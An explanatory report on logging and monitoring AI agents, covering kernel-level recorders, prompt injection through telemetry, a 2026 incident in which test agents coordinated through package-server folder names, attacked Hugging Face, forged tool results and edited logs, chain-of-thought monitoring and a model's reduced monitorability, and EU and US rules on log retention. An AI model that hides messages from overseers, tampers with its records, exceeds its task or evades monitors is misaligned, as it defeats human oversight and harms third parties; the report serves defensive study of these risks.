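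This adds 4.5% to 8.0% to running time, compared with 1.7% to 4.5% for AgentSight on the same tasks. Labels can also spread too far. If an agent edits a settings file that dozens of programs read at start-up, all of them may be labelled as the agent's work. AgentLoupe limits how labels spread, but its developers have not yet measured how often it links unrelated events or misses real links. Two successful demonstrations show that the method can work, but they are not enough to justify relying on it when accusing an agent of something.

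### What else the recorder captures

A recorder in the kernel can record activity from every program on the machine, including the developer's personal programs and those of other logged-in users, whereas a hook receives only the agent's own events. Probes in a shared encryption library may copy text from mail or backup software as well as from the agent.

How much text is recorded depends heavily on the probes. If they record only system calls, the log of the repair contains the configuration file's path but not the password inside it. In the version where the model writes out a database login, the password appears in the recorded command, and possibly again when the shell starts the database program. A full trace of the model calls would contain far more copies.

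Adding the encryption probes brings all those copies back. The probes also capture the shop's provider key, which agent hooks normally don't receive. Each request to a model provider carries the key in its header, so the 20 model calls would add 20 copies of it unless the recorder removed them. Thieves targeted this kind of key in the autumn's breaches.

The recorder needs considerable power over the machine. OpenTelemetry's *OBI security, permissions, and capabilities* lists six Linux capabilities, or separate administrator powers, for recording applications without full root access. One lets a program read files even when their permissions forbid it, and another lets it inspect other processes. An intruder who took over the recorder would gain those powers. Two capabilities can be enough if the owner records only simple network metrics.

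Agent-Warden offers a useful compromise by following processes and files without reading any traffic to the model. In its developers' tests, it added 0.2% to 3.5% to running times. It can show that a file written by the agent led to a later action, but not the requests from the developer or the model. Other products let the owner choose what to record. New Relic's eBPF monitor records metadata about model calls and has a separate setting for prompts and replies.

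Limiting the recorder to the agent's process tree keeps other programs out of the recording, but it misses scripts the agent schedules, because the scheduler starts them outside that tree. Giving the agent its own virtual machine is usually better. The recorder can then capture everything in that machine, including the scheduler, without recording the developer's mail.

The separate machine also helps keep the agent away from the recorder. Zheng and colleagues call the points where they record "tamper-proof", which is too strong. Cui and colleagues more carefully require that the kernel and the program that loads the recorder be trustworthy, and that the agent not have gained control of the kernel. The agent therefore needs an account without administrator rights, as it does with a local log.

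### Text in a trace that gives orders

Telemetry often includes text that strangers wrote. If someone sends the shop's website a request with an odd header, the server may write the header into an error log, which an agent then reads when it investigates the error. This is prompt injection, in which a model treats text as an instruction when it should treat it as data. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes attacks in which crafted requests planted misleading telemetry and led operations agents to compromise their own systems. Cleaning the telemetry according to its structure blocked the attacks without harming the agents' normal work.

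A model that reviews another agent's trace is also at risk from instructions hidden in that trace. AgentSight sends its joined record to a second language model for review. In one test, a web page contained hidden instructions for a coding agent to send a system file to an outside server, and the second model correctly flagged the session. Those instructions were aimed at the coding agent, so the test does not show how the reviewer would respond to instructions written for it.

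*Agent-Native Telemetry* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes withholding free text from the model unless the model requests it. The main record contains facts in fixed fields, such as a service's name, old state and new state. Error messages and other free text go into a separate store, and the main record holds a hash of the text and a reference to it. If the model requests the text, a gateway checks it against the hash and delivers it between markers that label it as untrusted. The hash check can detect changes made after the text was stored, but not text that was already malicious.

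Researchers hid 50 malicious instructions in web headers and error reports, then asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to diagnose the fault. With ordinary text logs, 39 of the 50 attacks succeeded. With OpenTelemetry's format written as JSON, 31 succeeded, so a common format offers little protection by itself. None succeeded when the free text was stored separately. GPT-4o gave similar results.

The model never followed the malicious instruction in the 50 trials, which is good evidence that a model is safer when it doesn't read the malicious text. In 48 trials, it reached its diagnosis without opening any of that text. It opened the text in the other two and resisted the instruction both times. Two trials are far too few to judge the markers, since even markers that failed half the time would work in both trials a quarter of the time. He and Yu describe the markers as a mitigation, not a formal guarantee.

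Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may resist more of the attacks on ordinary logs. The attacks were also chosen in advance. An attacker who knew the design might leave the text alone and cause real errors that point to the wrong service. The fixed fields would record those errors accurately, and the model could still reach the wrong conclusion.

The agent in their system also reads telemetry about services it is meant to repair, whereas a reviewer of agents reads telemetry about another agent. A model can often diagnose a failing service from its states and error codes, but a reviewer of the web shop repair has to read the edit itself, including any comment planted in it.

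The design also assumes that the programs producing the records are trustworthy, and it doesn't cover machines that an attacker controls. Separating out the text doesn't remove the need for a protected recorder, because an agent that can take over the program writing its record can put false facts in the fixed fields with valid signatures.

The two approaches work well together when the facts come from the kernel. A fixed program could report to the reviewing model that a test run opened a file marked as secret and contacted a host outside the approved list. It should send these categories rather than the raw names, because an attacker can choose a file's name, and a Linux filename can hold a sentence such as "reviewers should approve this session".

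Some sessions will still need a model to read the text. The shop can limit the damage from an injected comment by giving that model no tools and accepting only a few answers, such as "pass" or "refer to a person". The comment could still get a bad session passed, but it could not make the model copy the database password to a stranger's server. The model also shouldn't be able to cancel alerts from fixed rules, so the test run's connection to an unfamiliar address would reach a person even if the model approved it.

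## The Hugging Face investigation: what central records made visible

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Investigators could reconstruct this because OpenAI still had the agents' transcripts and messages and could compare them. The investigation is the strongest public case for keeping central records. But OpenAI had many of these records during the attack, and it did not link its agents to the attack until a week after it ended.

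### How investigators joined the records

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to use a known flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. Some of the tasks are probably impossible. In its *Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI writes that no model has solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other came from that group. Agents that were stuck discovered that they shared a server for software packages, where they could leave messages by creating folders and using the message as the folder's name.

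METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had two main sets of records:

- a copy of the message folders, with about 1.2 million entries that made up more than 70,000 messages and files
- about 1,300 transcripts, each with one agent's actions and its raw chain of thought

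Agents signed their messages with made-up names, so the investigators searched the transcripts for the action that had written each message. In a random sample of 100 messages, they found the exact action for 93 and only the agent for another six. They could also find which agents had read a message. The transcripts gave only rough start and end times, so the investigators looked for moments when an agent happened to check the clock, then estimated the times in between. Ordinary spans include timestamps, which would have made this work unnecessary.

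At first, METR had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. They covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity, and METR could not tell from them how sophisticated the coordination was. METR did not learn that agents had falsified some tool results until OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected because the agent had used the message folders. An owner who forwards only the sessions that match a rule could get a similarly partial picture.

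### One machine's log and the combined record

Even if each agent's machine had kept its own log and nobody had combined them, a local observer that could read the agent's reasoning could have detected from a single log that something was wrong. Many agents wrote excitedly there about finding the others, and some noted that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task.

But a single agent's log could not have shown how the agents organised the work. One agent with an impossible task passed its notes to a newer agent that had the same task and a larger budget. The newer agent sent out hundreds of assignments, which METR estimates at about 10% of all assignments during its active periods. The recipients often passed parts of the work on to others. In a random sample of 30 transcripts, nine agents had received work that originated with the newer agent, although their own logs might contain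 only the last sender's name.

Credentials spread in the same way. One agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet and posted them for the others. Another agent's log would contain the message with the credentials but no record of where the first agent had found them.

| Question | One machine's log | Transcripts and messages combined |
|---|---|---|
| Did this agent use the message folders? | Yes | Yes |
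| Who wrote a message that it read? | A made-up name | Usually the agent and the exact action |
| Where did its assignment come from? | The last sender | Often the chain back to a coordinator |
| What happened to the information it posted? | Only the replies it read | Which agents read it and what they did next |
| How many agents took part? | Unknown | About 1,200 exchanged messages; about 700 joined the attack |

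If OpenAI had left the logs on the agents' machines until after the incident, they could have been lost or altered. Temporary machines lose their history, and these agents had a motive to tamper. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the flag. At least 20% showed a clear interest in altering the record, and agents commonly edited the logs they could reach. Those edits did not affect METR's transcripts, because OpenAI recorded the transcripts through a different mechanism. This is good evidence for recording outside the agent's control and moving the log off its machine quickly.

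A combined record can be useful even if it contains little text. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, an average of 22 each. Seen from one machine, 22 new folders on a package server might look like a clumsy installation. But the server's log, or a count of new folders forwarded from each machine, could have shown that 53 machines were creating folders at the same time.

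The agents' messages to each other could be read only from the folder names. A filter that deletes file paths would have removed every message, while one that lets paths through as harmless metadata would have exported them all.

### Gaps and false entries

METR estimates that its transcripts cover a bit over 90% of the activity on the main message board. Some of the rest is missing because container resets wiped an agent's recent history or because transcripts ended early. Agents also exchanged some information outside that board. OpenAI copied the message folders on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored the folders. METR thinks it unlikely that agents changed the messages in any important way, but cannot rule it out.

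A complete log can also contain false entries. In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, an agent had falsified the result of a tool call. In one test, the agent appeared to run a command that should have printed `REAL`, but the transcript shows `SPOOFTEST` as the output, and the command never ran. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, and it might have missed more careful forgeries.

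OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs that reach its graders and monitors. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, unless the two describe different attempts or different logs. METR gives specific examples from transcripts OpenAI supplied, so an owner should assume this kind of forgery is possible.

OpenAI has since recommended write-once storage for agent transcripts, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. This prevents later edits, but it doesn't detect a tool result that was forged before it was stored. To catch that, the owner would need to compare the transcript with a second record, made by a recorder the agent does not control.

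Even with the raw reasoning available, the OpenAI and METR reports describe the agents' motive differently. OpenAI writes that the agents were trying to find the test's solutions. METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Many had already worked out how to produce the flag and were trying to make it look as if they had obtained it properly. METR's account explains more of the messages, including the large effort to falsify transcripts. Hugging Face could see only its own side of the attack. One of its employees, quoted in Fortune (2026), concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was exploring what it could do.

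Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens, so METR delegated much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The review used about $400,000 in credits, which OpenAI provided for free. The reviewing agents made mistakes. One missed a large amount of data for a chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing.

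GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, making up about 5% of the agents. METR found no case of the model lying in its analysis but isn't confident that METR would have noticed. Having another company's model reread a sample of the transcripts would be a useful check, though it would send them to one more recipient.

Whoever holds a central record controls who can study it. OpenAI set the dates for the investigation, could remove non-public information from METR's report and allowed only 30 direct quotations of raw reasoning. METR acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some drafting decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. Working at OpenAI's offices did keep the transcripts off METR's own systems, one of which had the database flaw described earlier.

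Outside access has since grown. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including METR, which can receive access to training data and monitoring systems. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes this but says it falls short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees.

### Warnings that did not stop the attack

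OpenAI's report describes several occasions on which its staff had evidence of the problem.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team notices an agent using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to an ExploitGym run and its message board; they advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After another alert, responders find that someone has taken over the package server, and shut it down |
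| 7 July | Cyber tests resume with a rebuilt server |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity starts OpenAI's investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs. Responders found the message board on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, and let the run continue. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the message board's significance. Storing more traces would not have fixed this. None of the agents alerted a person either, though METR found that between three and six considered it.

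According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace some credentials it had found among its agents' files, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. The companies had to compare their records to discover that the attack Hugging Face was investigating and the agent misbehaviour OpenAI was investigating were the same incident.

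OpenAI already used models to monitor chains of thought, but mainly for its own staff's coding agents, not for research runs like these. It now monitors research runs too. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If responders can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This might well have changed the decision on 27 June. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

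OpenAI tested the new system by replaying the July records. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The replay shows that the records contained enough evidence for an early alert, but it is weaker evidence that the system would catch an unfamiliar attack, because OpenAI expanded the monitoring after it knew what had happened.

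A real incident in September was a fairer test of the system. A model in training reached the live internet. The system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

### What the provider can see and a customer cannot

A model provider can monitor a model's internal activity as well as its text. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains that OpenAI's first layer of monitoring uses activation probes, small classifiers that look for suspicious patterns in that activity. A reviewing model then reads the reasoning and tool use. If it flags something, an investigating agent can examine the monitored agent's other transcripts and reconstruct the events.

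OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes do not flag. If it sampled each model call separately, a session of 20 calls, like the web shop repair, would have a 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64% chance of having at least one call reviewed, though the sampled call might be harmless. OpenAI sends activity from frontier training runs and its internal use of Codex straight to the reviewer, without using the probes.

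A customer of a hosted model cannot run such probes and often doesn't receive the raw reasoning. Codex receives the reasoning in encrypted form with a readable summary, and Claude Code blanks it out in its request logs. A local observer then has to judge the agent by its actions, messages and any summary. Someone who runs an open model on their own hardware can record the full reasoning and build their own probes.

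In the July attack, the agents' actions alone would have been enough to show wrongdoing, since they were using other people's credentials to enter a company's systems. Their reasoning could have given an earlier warning, because agents discussed whether the attack was within their task before they joined it. A summary of the reasoning might omit that discussion, and the customer could not check whether it had.

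OpenAI was in an unusually good position to investigate because it ran the model, the agents' machines and the package server. A provider normally runs only the model. If the web shop's agents attacked someone through a shared server, the provider would not have the server's log. If half the agents used another provider's model, neither provider would have all the model calls. The shop could combine all of these records on its own server.

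### Retention and zero data retention

An investigation can take longer than a provider or tracing service normally keeps text. METR received the fuller set of transcripts on 15 August. Under a 30-day limit, the default at Grafana Labs' hosted service, transcripts from 8 July would have been deleted on 7 August. An owner whose traces are kept only briefly therefore needs a way to suspend deletion as soon as an incident begins.

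When a provider keeps prompts and replies for a set period to investigate abuse, its staff can review an earlier session or compare several sessions from one account. Zero data retention (ZDR) prevents most of this because the provider agrees not to store the text after answering.

Zero data retention (ZDR) does not by itself prevent checks while the model is working, because the text and the model's internal activity are in the provider's memory at that point. A probe could still raise an alert, or the provider could refuse the request. But without stored text, a person would have little to review afterwards, and the provider could not replay old sessions through a better monitor, as OpenAI did with the July records. Customers should check whether their contract lets the provider keep sessions that a monitor flags.

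OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra says that the company monitors all external use of the model with tools. The overview does not give a retention period for flagged sessions. A zero-data-retention (ZDR) customer that wants to be able to investigate its agents has to keep its own records, including the text of tool calls, because the provider may have none.

### Keeping the reasoning away from the grader

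In reinforcement learning, automated graders score a model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's guidelines of 29 September recommend hiding the chain of thought from graders, so that models do not learn to evade the monitors that read it.

If a grader lowers the score whenever the reasoning mentions cheating, the model can score higher by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it. As an invented example, suppose a model cheats on 20 of 100 tasks and its reasoning mentions the cheating on 18 of them. After training with this grader, it might cheat on 15 tasks and mention it on one. The monitor's alerts would fall by 94%, but the cheating would fall by only 25%.

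The July transcripts fit this argument. Agents worked hard to falsify their tool results but showed no interest in disguising their reasoning, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read both. METR suggests this may be because OpenAI tries not to train on chains of thought, but it isn't sure. If so, that policy partly explains why investigators could learn so much about the agents' motives.

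Graders can still penalise cheating they find in the model's actions. OpenAI also recommends fixing the training tasks that reward cheating, which removes the incentive without teaching the model anything about the monitor.

Hiding the reasoning from graders may not be enough to keep it informative. OpenAI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected and sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI described the change as a "substantial decrease" in the model's system card, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

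These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to hide. OpenAI found no evidence of coded messages in the reasoning, and it says Astra breaks safety and security rules less often than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misconduct. But if a monitor caught 80% of Sol's misconduct and only 40% of Astra's, half as many flags would mean no improvement. A drop that large in the detection rate seems unlikely when nobody has told the model to hide, but the comparison may somewhat understate Astra's misconduct.

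OpenAI's overview does not identify the cause. Astra uses looped Transformers, which can repeat internal computation without writing out each step. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were worried mainly about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all.

An owner who changes models should therefore retest the observer on tasks with planted misconduct. If the observer raises fewer alerts on ordinary work, the new model may be behaving better or just writing less about what it does. The training problem can also arise on a small scale if an owner fine-tunes its own agent on sessions the observer has approved. The owner can use a second observer, kept out of that process, to check whether the agent has improved or has only learned to satisfy the first one.

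## European and American legal demands on agent logs

Some laws require organisations to keep records of what their AI systems do, and others limit how much they may record and for how long. The European Union's AI Act will require organisations to keep logs from systems it classes as high-risk for at least six months. The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), lets an organisation hold personal data only for as long as it needs to. In the United States, a court can order a company to keep records it was about to delete, and to give records to the opposing side in a lawsuit. OpenAI received both kinds of order after The New York Times sued it for copyright infringement.

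### Which agents need logs under the AI Act

The logging duties depend on what an agent is used for. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, gives examples from the Act's two lists of high-risk systems. Annex III covers uses such as employment screening, credit scoring, biometrics, education and critical infrastructure, and Annex I covers AI built into regulated products such as medical devices and machinery. An agent that ranks job applicants is therefore likely to be high-risk, while the agent that repairs the web shop's code normally is not.

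The shop could still come under these rules because of its observer. Annex III includes systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. An observer model that reads traces only to catch misbehaving agents has a different purpose, but if the shop also used it to score developers for their annual reviews, it would probably be a high-risk system that needs logs of its own.

The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and offers it or puts it into use under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. A bank that builds a credit-scoring agent for its own use is both, even if another company supplies the model. Three articles set out the main logging duties:

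- Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be capable of recording events automatically throughout its lifetime.
- Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months.
- Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for Annex I, but an amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*.

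### What the logs must contain and where they can be

Article 12 defines the logs by their uses, and Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* lists three: identifying when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, supporting the provider's monitoring after release, and helping the deployer monitor the system in operation. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* points out that the Act does not prescribe a format or, for most systems, any particular fields.

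Remote biometric identification is the exception, because its logs must include content. According to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.12*, they must include when each use took place, which database the system searched, who verified the result and the input that led to a match, which could be a photograph of someone's face.

For other systems, metadata alone may not be enough for the three purposes. In its engineering guide *Record-Keeping*, the appliedAI Institute interprets the first purpose as including identifying inputs that cause unwanted behaviour. Suppose a hiring agent rejects every applicant who has taken a career break. Metadata would show how many applications it processed and how long each took, but the deployer would need the applications, or references to them, to find the pattern.

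*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that even a log of inputs, outputs and tool calls falls short when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from confusion over roles, delegation and human oversight. For example, a log might show that a recruiter approved a rejection, but not whether the recruiter had the information needed to question it. This is a proposed and fairly demanding reading of the law, but a deployer can still follow the practical advice by recording who approved what and what information they had.

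None of the three articles specifies where the logs must be stored. They can be kept on a laptop, the deployer's own server or a hosted service, provided they last six months. Grafana Labs' default retention of 30 days would be too short, as would the life of a virtual machine that disappears after ten minutes. If only the company that serves the model has a copy, the deployer may not control the logs.

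Article 21 also lets authorities obtain a provider's logs by making a reasoned request. Help Net Security warns that a regulator may then ask for proof that nobody has altered the logs. Article 12 does not require a hash chain, but a hash stored outside the agent's reach would help the provider supply that proof.

### What the GDPR requires of a trace

The GDPR covers information about any identifiable person. In an agent's trace, this can include a developer's email address in the metadata or a customer's name in the text. Article 5 limits the data to what is necessary for a stated purpose. It also limits how long an organisation can keep the data in a form that identifies people, but doesn't set a number of days. If the shop uses its traces only to debug failed jobs, and developers nearly always debug them within two weeks, keeping everyone's full text for a year would be hard to justify.

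Data protection law can override the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs. datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging Under the EU AI Act* calls the minimum a "legal baseline" for retention schedules. But the shop can't use it to justify keeping ordinary coding traces, because the Act's logging duties don't apply to them. It needs its own reason, such as investigating security incidents. That is a good reason to keep some records for several months, though not necessarily every prompt.

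When the shop sends traces to a hosted service, the vendor usually becomes its processor, a company that handles personal data on the shop's instructions. The shop remains the controller, which decides why and how to use the data. Article 28 requires a contract that covers confidentiality, security, audits, and the return or deletion of the data when the service ends. The vendor also needs the shop's permission to add other processors, such as the provider of a model that scores the traces. If the vendor starts using the traces for its own purposes, it becomes a controller for that use.

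If the shop sends traces to a vendor outside the EU, the transfer rules apply. The shop can rely on a European Commission decision that the destination protects personal data adequately, or on safeguards such as the Commission's standard contract clauses. The rules may still apply if the traces are stored in Frankfurt, because the European Data Protection Board's guidelines say a transfer can also take place when a processor's staff outside Europe open the data remotely.

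After a breach, the vendor has to tell the shop without undue delay. The shop must notify its regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Article 32 requires both companies to take security measures that suit the risk.

Keeping a trace on an employee's laptop avoids sending the data to a tracing vendor and needing a contract with one. The employer is still the controller, because the employee is using the agent for work. It still has to limit what the recorder collects, delete old traces and protect the laptop. If a laptop with an unencrypted log is stolen, the employer may have to report a breach. If the disk is encrypted and the thief can't unlock it, the risk may be low enough that no report is required.

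Local storage makes some of these duties harder to meet. A customer can ask for a copy of their data or, in many cases, for its deletion, and the shop normally has one month to respond. It can search a central store for the customer's name, but if 40 developers keep their logs locally, it may have to search 40 laptops. The developers have rights over their data too. In Germany, a works council has a say in introducing technology that can monitor employees' behaviour, which may include an agent recorder installed by their employer.

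Replacing developers' names with codes reduces the risk, but the data is still personal for the shop, which holds the list of names. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that coded data might not be personal for a recipient with no reasonable means of identifying anyone. The data might still be personal for a tracing vendor if the spans also contain user names in folder paths.

### The order to keep deleted conversations

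The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023. It later argued that ChatGPT conversations could show the model reproducing Times articles, and that OpenAI was deleting this evidence. In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang refused a request to make OpenAI preserve all the conversations. She asked whether OpenAI could instead separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete.

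By May, OpenAI had still not said whether it would do this without a court order. Wang's *Order* (2025), dated 13 May, directed it to preserve and segregate all output data that it would otherwise delete from then on, including data that users had asked it to delete or that privacy laws might require it to delete. In a letter the next day, OpenAI (2025) objected that the order conflicted with its legal and contractual commitments to hundreds of millions of people and organisations. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

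According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and API customers except those with zero data retention. It did not affect Enterprise or Edu customers.

OpenAI normally removes API inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days. If the web shop's agent had used the API that summer without zero data retention, OpenAI would probably have had to keep the text of all 20 model calls, including the database password. The shop's own retention policy could not have prevented this, even though the shop was not a party to the lawsuit.

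The duty lasted 136 days, until 26 September. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) followed on 9 October. OpenAI could return to normal deletion for most new data but had to keep what it had already set aside. That requirement did not cover data from requests that originated in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. OpenAI also agreed to keep preserving data from accounts associated with a list of websites, mostly news sites, wherever the requests came from.

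OpenAI said only a small, audited legal and security team could open the preserved data. It had also warned that keeping logs longer, especially deleted chats, would create new risks of a breach, as The Decoder reported. That concern is reasonable, since leaked conversations that users thought they had deleted could be especially damaging.

### The order to produce 20 million conversations

A later dispute concerned conversations that OpenAI had retained in the ordinary way. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that the 20 million conversations were a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024, excluding business and API customers. Anderson Kill, a law firm, adds that the sample also excluded temporary and deleted chats. The production order therefore did not cover the deleted chats that OpenAI had been preserving since May.

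Wang's *Order* of 7 November 2025 required OpenAI to produce the whole sample after removing identifying details. She found that OpenAI had not explained why removing those details, together with an existing protective order that restricts how the parties use confidential material, would not protect users.

In a brief later that month, OpenAI (2025) argued that this would be among the largest transfers of private personal information a federal district court had ever ordered. It wrote that, by the plaintiffs' own figures, only 0.001% to 0.006% of the 20 million conversations were potentially useful to their case, which is 200 to 1,200 conversations. OpenAI wanted to search the sample and produce only the conversations that matched.

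Stein rejected that approach on 5 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026). The National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that he found no rule requiring a court to choose the least burdensome form of disclosure, and that he gave weight to users having submitted their conversations voluntarily. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter against reciting protected text.

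In a motion filed on 9 July 2026, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI deleted or compressed billions of conversations, and that the deletions continued after the preservation order. They also allege that OpenAI redacted the sample of 20 million logs so heavily that it was "unusable". They want the court to stop OpenAI from relying on the sample and to tell the jury about the deletions. The main copyright question was also undecided on 2 November, with a summary judgment ruling still pending, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

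### Court demands for local records

A company cannot avoid these demands by keeping its traces on laptops. Rule 34 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers electronic records in a party's "possession, custody, or control", which normally includes files on an employee's work computer. *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) treats AI conversation logs as electronic records that an opponent can request under this rule. Anderson Kill considers the OpenAI ruling relevant to any organisation that uses AI tools internally. Any request must still be relevant to the case and proportionate to its needs.

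American companies have to preserve relevant records once they reasonably expect a lawsuit. If the shop's recorders delete text after seven days, the shop has to suspend that deletion on every relevant laptop. If a company loses records because it didn't take reasonable steps to preserve them, and the records can't be replaced, a court can order measures under Rule 37(e) to repair the harm. The harshest measures, such as telling the jury to assume the lost records were unfavourable to the company, require proof that the company intended to deprive its opponent of them.

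The rule applies only to records that exist, so a company that never recorded the text of its agents' sessions generally has nothing to hand over. But it also has no transcript to defend itself with if a customer accuses its agent of causing damage.

European law does not fully protect agent logs from disclosure. The GDPR allows an organisation to refuse a deletion request when it needs the data for a legal claim. Its Article 48 restricts transfers that rest only on a foreign court's order, but other grounds may be available. The US Supreme Court held in *Aérospatiale* (1987) that a foreign law against disclosure does not remove an American court's power to order it. A European firm sued in the United States may therefore have to negotiate a narrower or redacted production that both legal systems will accept.

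### A German shop with customers in its test data

Suppose the web shop is in Germany and someone has copied 200 real customers' names and addresses into a test file. The agent reads the file after model call 5 of 20. With full request logging, the trace of this one repair contains 16 copies of the file, or 3,200 customer entries.

The shop is deciding whether to send full traces to a hosted service in the United States or keep the text on developers' laptops and send the service only filtered metadata.

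| Question | Full traces at the hosted service | Text on laptops, metadata at the service |
|---|---|---|
| Does the tracing vendor receive customers' data? | Yes, up to 3,200 entries from this repair | No, if the filter works |
| Does the shop need a processor contract with it? | Yes | Usually, because metadata can identify developers |
| Do the transfer rules apply to the traces? | Yes, for customers and developers | Yes, for any metadata that identifies developers |
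| How does the shop find one customer's data? | It searches the service | It searches the laptops |
| What could a breach at the vendor expose? | Customers' data and developers' activity | Developers' activity |
| Whom could a US court order to preserve the text? | The shop or the vendor | The shop |

The second arrangement is much easier to defend under the GDPR if the vendor needs only costs and timings. Under either arrangement, the model provider receives the customer file in 15 requests, so the shop needs a suitable contract with that provider, and legal grounds for the transfer if the provider is outside the EU.

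The first could still be lawful if the shop needs the text for central security reviews, but the shop would have to explain why it couldn't use its own server in Germany instead. Such a server would also suit a high-risk agent better than laptops, because the shop could enforce six months of retention in one place.

Replacing the real customers' details with invented ones before the agent opens the file would help more than either arrangement. The test would usually work just as well, and the real details would not reach the model requests, the laptop or the trace.
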